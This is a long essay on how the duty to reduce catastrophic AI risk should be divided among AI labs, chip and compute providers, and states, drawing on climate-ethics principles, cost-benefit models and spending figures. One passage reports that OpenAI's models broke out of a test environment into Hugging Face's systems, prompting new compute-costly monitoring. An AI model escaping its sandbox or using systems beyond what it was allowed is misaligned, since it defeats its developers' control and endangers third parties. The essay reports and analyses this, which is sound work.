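# Who should pay for and carry out the reduction of catastrophic AI risk: labs, compute providers and states

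## What a remedial duty is and why AI risk raises the question

A remedial duty is a special duty to put right a bad or dangerous situation, and it falls on particular agents rather than equally on everyone. The political philosopher David Miller described the problem behind it in "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001). Some people are badly off and many agents could remedy their situation, but without a principle for picking out one or a few of those agents, each can wait for the rest. Miller thought it intolerable to leave the problem unresolved, and wrote that we are "morally bound to hold somebody" responsible (quoted in Brooks 2011, *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*).

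Catastrophic AI risk presents the same problem. It is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, up to human extinction. The harm could come from people who use AI to make weapons, or from AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. Lowering the risk takes research, testing, security and enforced rules. Many organisations could supply some of this, and each has reason to hope that others will. Miller explained in his lectures *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008) that if the duty to act belongs to "human beings collectively", nobody in particular has a defined task and everyone can pass it along.

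### Blame, law and the duty not to create the danger

A ship's captain who comes across people in a lifeboat has a remedial duty to help them, even though the captain has done nothing wrong. An agent can therefore have a remedial duty without being to blame for the danger, though an agent who is to blame may owe more as a result.

Legal liability also differs from a remedial duty, because it depends on what statutes and courts will enforce, and an agent may have a moral duty that no court would enforce. Liability that falls due only after extinction could never be enforced because, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out, nobody would be alive to pay, whereas a moral duty to reduce the risk applies beforehand.

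There is also a prior duty not to create the danger. Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs, and some risks may be wrong to impose at any price. If training a model is wrong for that reason, the company should not train it, and donating to safety research does not change that. The remedial question arises because the danger already exists and somebody has to deal with it. Even a person who thinks all work on the most advanced AI should stop needs an answer, because someone would have to pay the inspectors who check that the halt holds.

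Climate ethics does not always keep these two duties apart. Mintz-Woo's *Compensation Duties*, a 2023 survey of the main climate principles, also proposes his own principle, that emitting is wrong only if the emitter fails to pay for the effects on others. This view may be sensible for carbon, but it is much harder to accept when the harm could kill the people owed the payment.

### Looking back and looking forward

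Responsibility can be backward-looking, for what one has already done or caused, or forward-looking, for bringing about a better state of affairs from now on. A remedial duty is always forward-looking because it is a duty to get something done, but the reason a given agent has it may well lie in the past.

Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, distinguishes reparatory from remedial reasoning. Reparatory reasoning starts from who did damage or gained by it and who lost, then transfers the gains proportionately to those who lost. Remedial reasoning starts from a problem too serious to leave alone and assigns responsibility for dealing with it. The responsible agent may be the one who caused the problem, but may equally be one who is merely able to help. Iris Marion Young, a political theorist whom Erck quotes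 in *Taking responsibility responsibly*, held that political responsibility "seeks less to reckon debts than to bring about results".

The duty to pay and the duty to do the work can also fall on different parties. Maria Hedlund, a political scientist at Lund University in Sweden, explains in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* (2022) that a responsible agent has to ensure that the outcome comes about, but need not produce it itself. This matters for AI because those with the money do not always have the skill. A chip maker with large profits and few safety researchers could pay a university to do the research. A company with an unreleased model may have to run the tests itself, since nobody else has access to the model, even if somebody else ought to pay for them.

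### Labs, compute providers and states

The most obvious candidates for the duty are the labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They decide how to train a model, how to test it, how well to guard it against theft and when to release it. Compute providers make AI chips or rent out the data centres in which labs train and run their models, so they control who gets computing power, how much and on what terms. States, unlike companies, can bind every firm in their territory by law, tax those firms and fund research with public money. The categories overlap somewhat, since Google, for example, trains frontier models but also designs chips and rents out data centres.

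In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate, from 1 to 5, how responsible various actors are for addressing 24 risks. Over several rounds, the experts saw one another's reasons and could revise their ratings. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 to 5 on nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the survey treated as one group. Infrastructure providers, which include suppliers of data as well as computing power, received comparatively low ratings.

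The ratings show whom experts would pick but reveal little about their reasons. The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a high score for labs could mean that labs cause the risk, that they know how to reduce it, or that they ought to take the lead for some other reason. The definition does not include profit, so an expert who thought that chip makers owe something because they have profited from AI had no obvious way to record that view.

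A high rating also doesn't mean that a company regards the duty as its own. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies, found that companies in the roles experts judged most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. Of the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk and 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue the wrong goals. Public acknowledgement is an imperfect sign, since a company may manage a risk without mentioning it publicly, and the sample left out several leading labs because they were not listed on a stock exchange. Still, the results are roughly what one would expect if each company thought the worst risks were someone else's responsibility.

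Collins, in *Distributing States' Duties* (2016), gives the standard argument that states can hold moral duties even though they have no conscience. They have clear rules of membership and a procedure for reaching decisions that is distinct from any member's own, and they act through the people that procedure authorises. A company with a board and officers meets the same conditions. Hedlund contrasts such bodies with the passengers on a train, or with a loose network of contractors in which each is responsible only for its own part. On this test, OpenAI or the French state can hold a duty, but "the AI industry" cannot until it organises itself.

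Hedlund and the philosopher Erik Persson, also at Lund, are more sceptical. They suspect that in the deepest sense only individuals can be responsible, but they treat companies and states as responsible because this works in practice and the law already does it. That practical sense is probably enough for dividing up a burden. Collins points out that when a state does its duty, individuals bear the cost, through higher taxes or less public money for other things. When a company does its duty, the cost falls on shareholders, customers or staff.

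### The three grounds

Three principles dominate the argument about who should bear the burden of climate change, and each has a counterpart for AI:

- The contribution principle holds that those who cause a problem should bear the cost of remedying it, in proportion to their part in it; climate writers call it "polluter pays".
- The capacity principle holds that those most able to remedy a problem should do so, whoever caused it; its climate name is "ability to pay".
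- The benefit principle holds that those who gain from the activity behind a problem should bear the cost of remedying it, or "beneficiary pays".

An example from Collins helps distinguish the grounds for a remedial duty. A mountaineer is injured and needs help to get down. If a teammate caused the accident, that is a reason for her to go with him. If he may need carrying, that is a reason to send the strongest climber. We can add benefit to the example with a third companion, who reached the summit only because the injured man had spent the morning fixing ropes for her. All three could be the same person, and in Collins's version one woman caused the injury, is an excellent climber and is the victim's sister. A lab may be in a similar position, because it helps to create the risk, knows more than almost anyone about reducing it, and earns money from the technology.

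In climate policy, capacity mostly means a country's ability to pay. For AI, it also includes technical skill, access to the models and the legal power to make others comply, which do not closely follow wealth.

### What carries over from climate change

Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years over how to divide the burden of dealing with a danger that many agents produce and no world government controls. Much of what they have learned applies to AI unchanged. Miller argues that when nobody can enforce an agreement, the parties will keep to it only if they think their share is fair. He also notes that having to argue from principle rules out positions such as "We do nothing, but everybody else does something". AI developers face a similar problem. Saeri and colleagues observe that a lab that slows down to make its models safer bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while everybody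 benefits.

Other parts of the climate argument apply less well to AI. Miller would assign duties to states first and let each state divide the cost among its own citizens. One of his reasons is that no agency could enforce targets set for billions of separate people. That reason is much weaker for a handful of labs, since one can name each lab and say what it should do. His other main reason, respect for national self-determination, applies better, because countries may reasonably differ over whether to fund safety work from a tax on AI companies or from general revenue.

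Another difference is that climate policy deals largely with a problem people have already caused, whereas the worst harm from AI has not happened and may never happen. If the duty comes from causing harm, nobody yet has a duty based on an AI catastrophe, so the contribution principle needs to be restated in terms of risk. Much of climate ethics also concerns compensating victims. Compensation could help the survivors of an AI disaster, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so the only useful response to that risk is prevention.

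The size of the danger is disputed. The experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Because the estimates vary so much, an agent asked to pay for reducing a risk can easily contest the amount by disputing how large the risk is.

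The contributors to AI risk are easier to identify and hold responsible than the contributors to climate change. The polluter-pays principle is hard to apply to emitters who have died, or who did not know, and could not have been expected to know, what their emissions would do. Mintz-Woo also describes the non-identity problem: large policy changes affect who is later born, so it can be unclear whether past emissions made any particular future person worse off. These problems mostly do not arise for AI if catastrophe would come within a few years, because most of the potential victims are already alive and the companies still exist. The companies' leaders also cannot easily plead ignorance. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* recounts that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

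The contrast is one of degree, however. Mintz-Woo cites research that traces most historical emissions, excluding those from land-use change, to a surprisingly small number of companies and public bodies. A short list of AI contributors also leaves open how much each has contributed.

The remedy seems to be the hardest part of the AI case. Limiting warming requires cutting emissions, and negotiators can set a cap and divide it in tonnes. Nobody can specify the equivalent for AI, because part of the remedy is research whose results do not exist yet. Even assuming that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, the experts in the same survey still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five of the 24 risks. This uncertainty complicates two ideas that any division of the burden relies on. An agent's fair share is the part of the total burden it would bear if every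 duty-bearer complied, and the shortfall is the part left undone when some of them default. Both presuppose a total, but for AI any figure for that total is provisional, and money may not be the scarce resource.

### Earlier work on AI

An early attempt to carry the climate principles over came from a project at Lund University which ran from 2019 to 2023 with money from the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation. Its aim, according to Lund University's *How will different distributions of responsibility affect the long-term development*, was to find out how different ways of assigning forward-looking responsibility would affect safety, democracy and the progress of AI itself. Out of it came Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands?*, published online that year and in a journal issue of 2022, who took five principles from climate ethics and applied each to the development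 of AI:

- Effectiveness: responsibility goes to whoever will achieve most with it.
- Equality: everyone takes an equal part, or else responsibility goes wherever it will spread the risks and benefits of AI more evenly.
- Desert: agents take on responsibility according to what they have done.
- Need: the measure is how vulnerable people are to the effects of AI, whether that decides who takes responsibility or whom the result should favour.
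- Ability: responsibility follows knowledge, money, control and political influence.

Desert, which they recast as a matter of creating risks and possible benefits, is close to the contribution principle, and ability is roughly the capacity principle. Nothing on the list corresponds to "beneficiary pays."

The paper is mainly about what individuals, as consumers and citizens, should do to steer AI in a good direction. It discusses companies and governments mostly for comparison, suggesting that they should probably carry more of the burden than most people, partly because responsibility ought to come with influence. It does not compare the responsibilities of labs, chip makers and states with one another. It considers whether each of the five principles can apply, but does not try to settle which is right.

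Hedlund's article on the EU comes closer to the question. It sets out the principles of contribution, benefit and "position", the last meaning that an agent who is well placed to act should do so, whoever caused the problem. She treats capacity separately, as a basic requirement for any responsible agent. One of the three issues she studies is artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's), which EU policymakers gradually dropped from their discussions. She tentatively suggests that capacity and position together seem the best basis for deciding who should deal with it, and that contribution may apply too, as perhaps does benefit. On her account, technical experts would have to do the work, but policymakers should arguably regulate a threat to human existence. More recently, for *Distribution of responsibility for AI development* (2025), Hedlund and Persson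 interviewed people in companies, parliaments, research institutes and campaigning organisations, and found that they treated influence as an important basis for responsibility. The interviews are useful evidence of what insiders believe, though they cannot show that those beliefs are right.

Even in 2026, there appears to be very little philosophical work on how labs, compute providers and states should divide the duty among themselves. Work in neighbouring fields addresses parts of the question. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) carried a proposal to make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what any one of them could pay, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses catastrophic risk among the social costs of AI. Mulligan (2026), in *AI distribution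 and Shapley value*, announced a paper that separates what developers put into their models from what the public put in, as part of a case for taxing AI systems. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that countries share responsibility according to their level of development and technological capacity. None of these assesses a chip maker, a lab and a government on the same three grounds.

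## What reducing the risk would cost and who bears the cost now

Working out each party's fair share requires some idea of the total burden. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tried to estimate that total with the method US agencies use to judge safety rules. The agencies value a life at about $10 million, a figure they infer from how people treat small risks, for example how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs.

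Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing a given person. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000. That is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000), but the payment protects the rest of the person's life and can be spread over the years before the danger arrives. Over two decades it comes to $5,000 a year, and Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP annually could be justified. By comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of around 0.3%, though Jones acknowledges that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount.

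The $100,000 is what it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. Real spending would remove only part of it, so the estimate also has to account for how effective the spending is.

### Jones's model

In the model, one person who stands for the whole population divides income between consumption and safety. A single risk of extinction arrives at the end of a period of several years, and safety spending lowers it, with diminishing returns. The best division satisfies

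s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk, V is the value of the rest of a person's life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries cautious values: 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V. The right-hand side is then 1.8%, so the best share is a little under 2% of GDP.

For the full results he specified how quickly spending works and gave each uncertain input a range.

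| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no safety spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

At the baseline values, the best share to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. All these figures ignore future generations. When Jones gave weight to one future generation as large as the present one, the mean rose to 18.4% and the best share was zero in only 15% of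 runs.

The best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones gives an approximate test for this, which multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best amount is zero. At the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. Changing only the share of the risk that spending could remove, from half to a tenth, lowers the product to 0.6. Changing only the risk, from 1% to 0.1%, lowers it to 0.3. The ranges for risk, removable share and effectiveness all start at zero, so many random draws combine low values and produce a best amount of zero.

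A result of zero can therefore mean that the danger is tiny, or that it is real and money can do little about it. In the second case, slowing or stopping development might still be worthwhile, but Jones assumes that AI will be developed and so does not compare this option with safety spending.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley check whether a list of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters passes the cost-benefit test that the US government already applies to road safety and pollution. They do not try to find the best amount to spend. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They estimate that the whole list would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade.

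They assume that the measures would cut the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Since the catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the argument does not depend on special concern for the distant future.

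AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest is for biosecurity. The calculation therefore supports the whole list but is little evidence for the AI spending alone. On the same assumptions, $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley also note that a measure costing $1 trillion for the same 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk would be too expensive for the United States alone but worth it for a group of countries that split the bill. Whether the work happens therefore depends partly on how countries divide the cost.

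The recommendation of $10 billion over a decade comes to $1 billion a year. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones recommended far more, at least 1% of US GDP, or over $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

A serious objection to both is that nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety spending lowers the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of a 0.1-percentage-point reduction only by saying that the measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. Jones's model is extremely sensitive to this kind of guess. The best amount to spend is 5.9% of GDP, or more than $1.8 trillion a year, if spending could remove 20% of the risk, but zero if it could remove 10%. No existing evidence shows which of those two values is closer to the truth.

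This probably weakens Jones's percentages more than it weakens the case for spending something. One chance in 65,000 is a low threshold, and not knowing what works is a reason to fund research into it. But a company or government told to pay its share of 8% of GDP could reasonably reply that the total is not known to within a factor of ten.

Neither calculation determines who should pay, because willingness to pay measures what protection is worth to the people in danger. A family may value clean water at thousands of dollars a year and still think the factory upstream should buy the filter. Jones leaves the question open and ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

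### What the labs spend

Labs disclose very little about their safety spending, and what they do disclose is hard to convert into a dollar amount. The most specific recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute (the use of AI chips) from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers one week at one company, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work.

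*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, includes Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the percentage does not measure the whole effort. A team of twenty people studying how a model reasons may cost more in salaries than in chips.

Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI, puts the company's bill for computing power and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, a yearly rate of about $40 billion. If all of that had gone to research and the July week was typical, 6% would be about $2.4 billion a year, which is a rough ceiling on the compute cost. The real sum must be lower because Anthropic also uses its chips to serve customers, but the share used for customers can't be worked out from either figure.

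In August 2026, after its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the software company Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work. According to OpenAI, the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, which is much less than 20% of the company's total compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The company also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Those delays may have cost more than the monitoring, but they would not appear in any safety budget.

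OpenAI said that it would not bill customers for the monitoring, but a chip that checks an AI agent's actions cannot also answer a customer or train the next model. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan modelled where the compute for safety work should come from. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of AI progress unchanged. Taking it from research on more capable models slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better AI. In Gan's model, the better source depends on how much customers stand to gain from the finished technology. If the gain is large, customers lose a lot from delay, so they should give up the compute. If it is below a certain threshold, capability research should give up some too. In one of Gan's scenarios, taking compute from customers early on cuts the probability of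 catastrophe from 25% to 14%. The size of that effect, like Jones's results, depends on assumptions about how safety research works.

Published research doesn't fill the gap. A reader who replied to *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an online attempt to estimate this from public data, objected that labs rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable. A count of papers would therefore overstate safety's share of research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators monitor figures such as its compute shares, which would at least let someone outside the company check its claims. Compute suits this purpose because it is one of the easiest inputs to verify, as Anthropic argued in a passage quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*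 (Wheatley, 2026).

### What donors and governments spend

Philanthropists are more open about their spending. The largest of them is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports totals of $168 million for AI safety and security in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

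The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists eleven funders. Its entries add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. The bulletin calls many of its numbers best guesses. Its $350 million figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is a half-year figure doubled. Its 2025 total for Coefficient Giving is $400 million, about $50 million above the funder's own figure, perhaps because the two count different grants.

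The bulletin also forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will provide $250 million in 2026. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the foundation's Wojciech Zaremba wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but these cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. It is unclear how much will go to preventing AI systems from escaping human control.

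A shortage of people also limits this work. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is the main limit on its grantmaking, and that the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out. The shortage would immediately limit how much of a sudden $310 billion could be used, although higher pay and new training programmes could ease it over several years.

There appears to be no running total of what governments spend on reducing the risk, only scattered figures. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute in 2023. The US National Science Foundation has awarded $20 million in grants for AI safety research, which Shulman and Thornley call a promising step. That is 2% of the $1 billion a year in their own list. Governments also pay to make AI advance faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes them investing in infrastructure, data,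 talent and their own models.

On these figures, a few wealthy donors voluntarily pay for most of the safety work done outside companies. Companies decide for themselves how much to spend on their own safety work.

These sums are small compared with total AI spending. *AI is increasingly eating into VC fundings* reports that the research firm Gartner forecast $2.52 trillion in total AI spending for 2026. The $1.8 billion from donors is about 0.07% of that, and less than three weeks of Anthropic's compute bill. Jones's $310 billion would be about 12%. These ratios give only a sense of scale, because most of the spending in the forecast has nothing to do with frontier models.

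### Earlier promises and demands

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team working to control AI systems much smarter than people 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get compute, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that it never received the promised share.

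The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied to a stock of compute fixed in 2023. Josh You finds that OpenAI's compute spending has tripled each year. At that rate, a fifth of its 2023 spending is less than 1% of its 2026 spending.

Also in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in the journal *Science* for large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. No leading lab appears to have adopted the target. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of it, though the 6% is a share of compute rather than of budget. Gan cites a similar proposal made in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for minimum shares of compute for safety research. A lab may still be unwilling to act alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the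 documents for Anthropic's stock market listing that the company will not slow its frontier work unless the whole industry does.

### What the law requires of developers

The law mostly requires developers to plan and disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply. Following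 the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models is one way to show compliance. All these rules require some spending on testing, security and paperwork, but none sets a minimum budget for safety research or makes a developer pay for work done outside the company.

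## Causing the risk as a ground for duties

The most direct reason to charge the labs is that they are creating the danger. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Labs create catastrophic AI risk when they train, use and release the most capable models.
2. They know that they are creating it.
3. They could create less of it, by stopping, slowing down or taking more care.
4. Those who knowingly and avoidably put others in serious danger owe the remedy, in proportion to their part in it.

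If all four premises hold, labs have a remedial duty, and the greatest duty falls on those that add most to the risk. Chip makers and states may also have a remedial duty, since chip makers contribute to the risk by supplying hardware, and states by subsidising AI and competing over it.

### Where the principle comes from

The fourth premise is part of ordinary morality. In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), the philosopher Henry Shue started from the rule that people should clean up their own mess, which parents everywhere teach their children. He gave two reasons for it. People who have to pay for cleaning up have an incentive not to make messes that cost more than they are worth. It is also unfair to keep the benefit of an activity and leave other people with the costs without their consent. Shue concluded that those left worse off may demand that the offender carry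 extra burdens at least as large as the advantage the offender took. He added that someone who breaks a thing and expects another person to clean it up is treating that person as a servant.

Shue thought his principle was stronger than the "polluter pays" rule that the OECD adopted in 1974, which only requires prices to cover the cost of future pollution. In *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005), Simon Caney uses "polluter pays" more broadly, to cover past pollution as well. Under the OECD's rule, an AI lab would owe nothing for the models it has already released.

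Caney also distinguishes two versions of the principle. In the micro-version, one polluter pays for the effects of its own act. In the macro-version, polluters as a group pay for the pollution they cause together, each in proportion to its emissions. Climate change needs the macro-version because nobody can match a particular flood to a particular factory. AI risk probably needs both versions. If a model escaped from a lab's control, investigators might well trace it to that lab, but the labs together produce the competitive pressure that leads each of them to hurry.

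### Caney's three limits

Caney defends the principle but thinks it leaves gaps, which he would fill by asking the wealthy to pay. *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged* (Caney, 2010) describes three of these gaps.

One problem with charging past emitters is that many of them are dead. This matters little for AI while the labs are still in business, but it would matter more if a lab went bankrupt after releasing a model that other people kept using. Caney considers charging long-lived bodies, such as states and corporations, for what their earlier members did, but objects that this is unfair to present members who had no say. This objection has some force for citizens, who mostly did not choose their country, but much less for shareholders, who chose to buy into a lab and can sell their shares.

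Some climate change may have natural causes. Its victims need protection just as much, but there is no polluter to charge. Caney cites an estimate that the sea will rise by nearly two metres in Bangladesh by 2100, with only 70 centimetres due to human-made climate change. AI can likewise add to dangers that exist without it. Terrorists could try to engineer a pandemic without AI, for example, but AI may make it easier. On the contribution principle, a lab owes for the increase in risk and somebody else has to pay for the rest. Labs might therefore not owe a large part of the total cost, because most of the spending that Shulman and Thornley recommend is on biosecurity.

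Finally, some polluters are poor, and paying for the emissions they need to live would keep them poor. This excuse seems unlikely to apply to a frontier lab. At most, it might protect a university or small firm in a poor country that adapts someone else's model.

Caney's 2005 article has a different list. It still includes emitters who have died, but adds polluters who could not have known they were causing harm and polluters who refuse to pay. Refusal to pay is as much of a problem for AI as for climate change.

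### What the labs knew

Nineteenth-century factory owners did not know that carbon dioxide would change the climate. Shue argues that it would be unfair to punish them, for instance by charging double damages, but fair to make them pay for the damage they did. Caney finds this too harsh on people who could not have known. In 2010 he proposed that an innocently ignorant polluter should pay, but only up to the amount it gained from the polluting activity.

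The leading labs do not need this concession. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement on extinction risk from AI, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that the statement put this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and that Bengio and Hinton also signed it. Also in 2023, governments at a summit in Britain recognised that frontier developers have a responsibility to make their systems safe. Climate writers often argue that emitters could no longer plead ignorance after 1990, when the United Nations' climate panel published its first report. For these three labs, the equivalent date can hardly be later than 2023.

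A lab might answer that it knew only that a catastrophe was possible. Caney discusses a similar excuse from people who emitted greenhouse gases when the science was still unsettled. He finds it intuitive that they should pay less than those who knew, but sees no obvious way to decide how much less. The excuse is weaker for AI if the duty comes from creating a risk, because a lab that knows there is a serious chance of disaster already knows the fact that grounds the duty.

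The statement is limited evidence because it concerns AI in general, and a signatory could sincerely believe that his own company lowers the risk. It would also be perverse for a lab to owe more than a silent competitor because its leaders were candid. Caney's test avoids this because it depends on what an agent could reasonably have been expected to know. A lab whose leaders never signed anything still employs people who have read the same research, so it could be expected to know about the risk too.

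### A duty before any catastrophe

Because no AI catastrophe has happened yet, premise 1 has to rest on risk rather than past harm. Persson and Hedlund also base responsibility on risk, giving more of the responsibility for steering AI to those who have created or are creating risks from it. They extend the idea to people who create possible benefits, which is odd if responsibility is only a burden but makes more sense if, as they argue, it also brings influence.

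In *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens*, Edward Page (2011) argues that holding an agent responsible for an outcome normally requires a harmful event, an identifiable victim and a way of tracing the harm back to the agent. This is a reason to doubt that raising a risk is enough to ground a duty when there is no victim and no traceable culprit. Page was writing about greenhouse gases, which mix in the atmosphere so that nobody can tell who emitted them.

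Page's conditions make sense for compensation, since a court needs to know who is owed payment and for what, but they fit prevention less well. A builder who digs a deep hole across a public footpath has to fence it before anyone falls in, without knowing who would. Like the hole, a powerful model is dangerous before it harms anyone.

People disagree about whether imposing a risk in itself wrongs those exposed to it. On one view, a risk that never leads to harm leaves everyone as they were, so nobody has a complaint. On the other, the risk makes people's prospects worse even if they turn out to be lucky. *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset*, by the philosophers Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity, distinguishes acts that make people's prospects worse from acts that only have some chance of changing who gets hurt, as almost any act does. Setting off for work a minute late alters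 the traffic, and so perhaps who has an accident, but it need not make anyone's prospects worse. Putting a toxin into a river makes prospects worse for everyone downstream. Training a dangerous model seems much more like polluting the river.

Even so, making someone's prospects slightly worse cannot always be wrong. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, points out that car brakes can fail and electrical appliances can start fires, yet it is permissible to drive and use toasters. He asks what such activities look like under contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. In its *ex ante* form, the theory compares people's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky, so a small risk may be acceptable if each person also stands to gain. The *ex post* form considers the harms people actually suffer,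 and a death counts in full however unlikely it was. A lab that expects AI to cure diseases will naturally prefer the *ex ante* form.

The legal scholar George Fletcher proposed a test that does not require choosing between them. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports it as a reason to make AI developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. Fletcher would hold people strictly liable when they create "disproportionate, excessive risk of harm, relative to the victim's risk-creating activity". Drivers endanger one another to about the same degree, so they have little ground for complaint against each other. But a lab in California that creates a chance of extinction imposes far more risk on a farmer in Malawi than the farmer imposes on the lab.

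The remedial duty probably holds however this dispute is settled. Someone who thinks mere risk wrongs nobody can still agree that the builder must fence the hole. But the dispute does affect how much a lab owes. A lab doing something permissible owes reasonable precautions at a reasonable price, while one that is already wronging people owes the remedy even at great cost to its business.

### "If we did not build it, others would"

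Labs often defend themselves by pointing to their rivals. Suppose that Lab A and Lab B each build a model that would create a 10% chance of catastrophe on its own, and that having both models adds nothing to the risk. Each lab can correctly say that the risk would still have been 10% without its model, yet the two labs alone produced that risk. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it shows that an agent can contribute to a danger without affecting its size.

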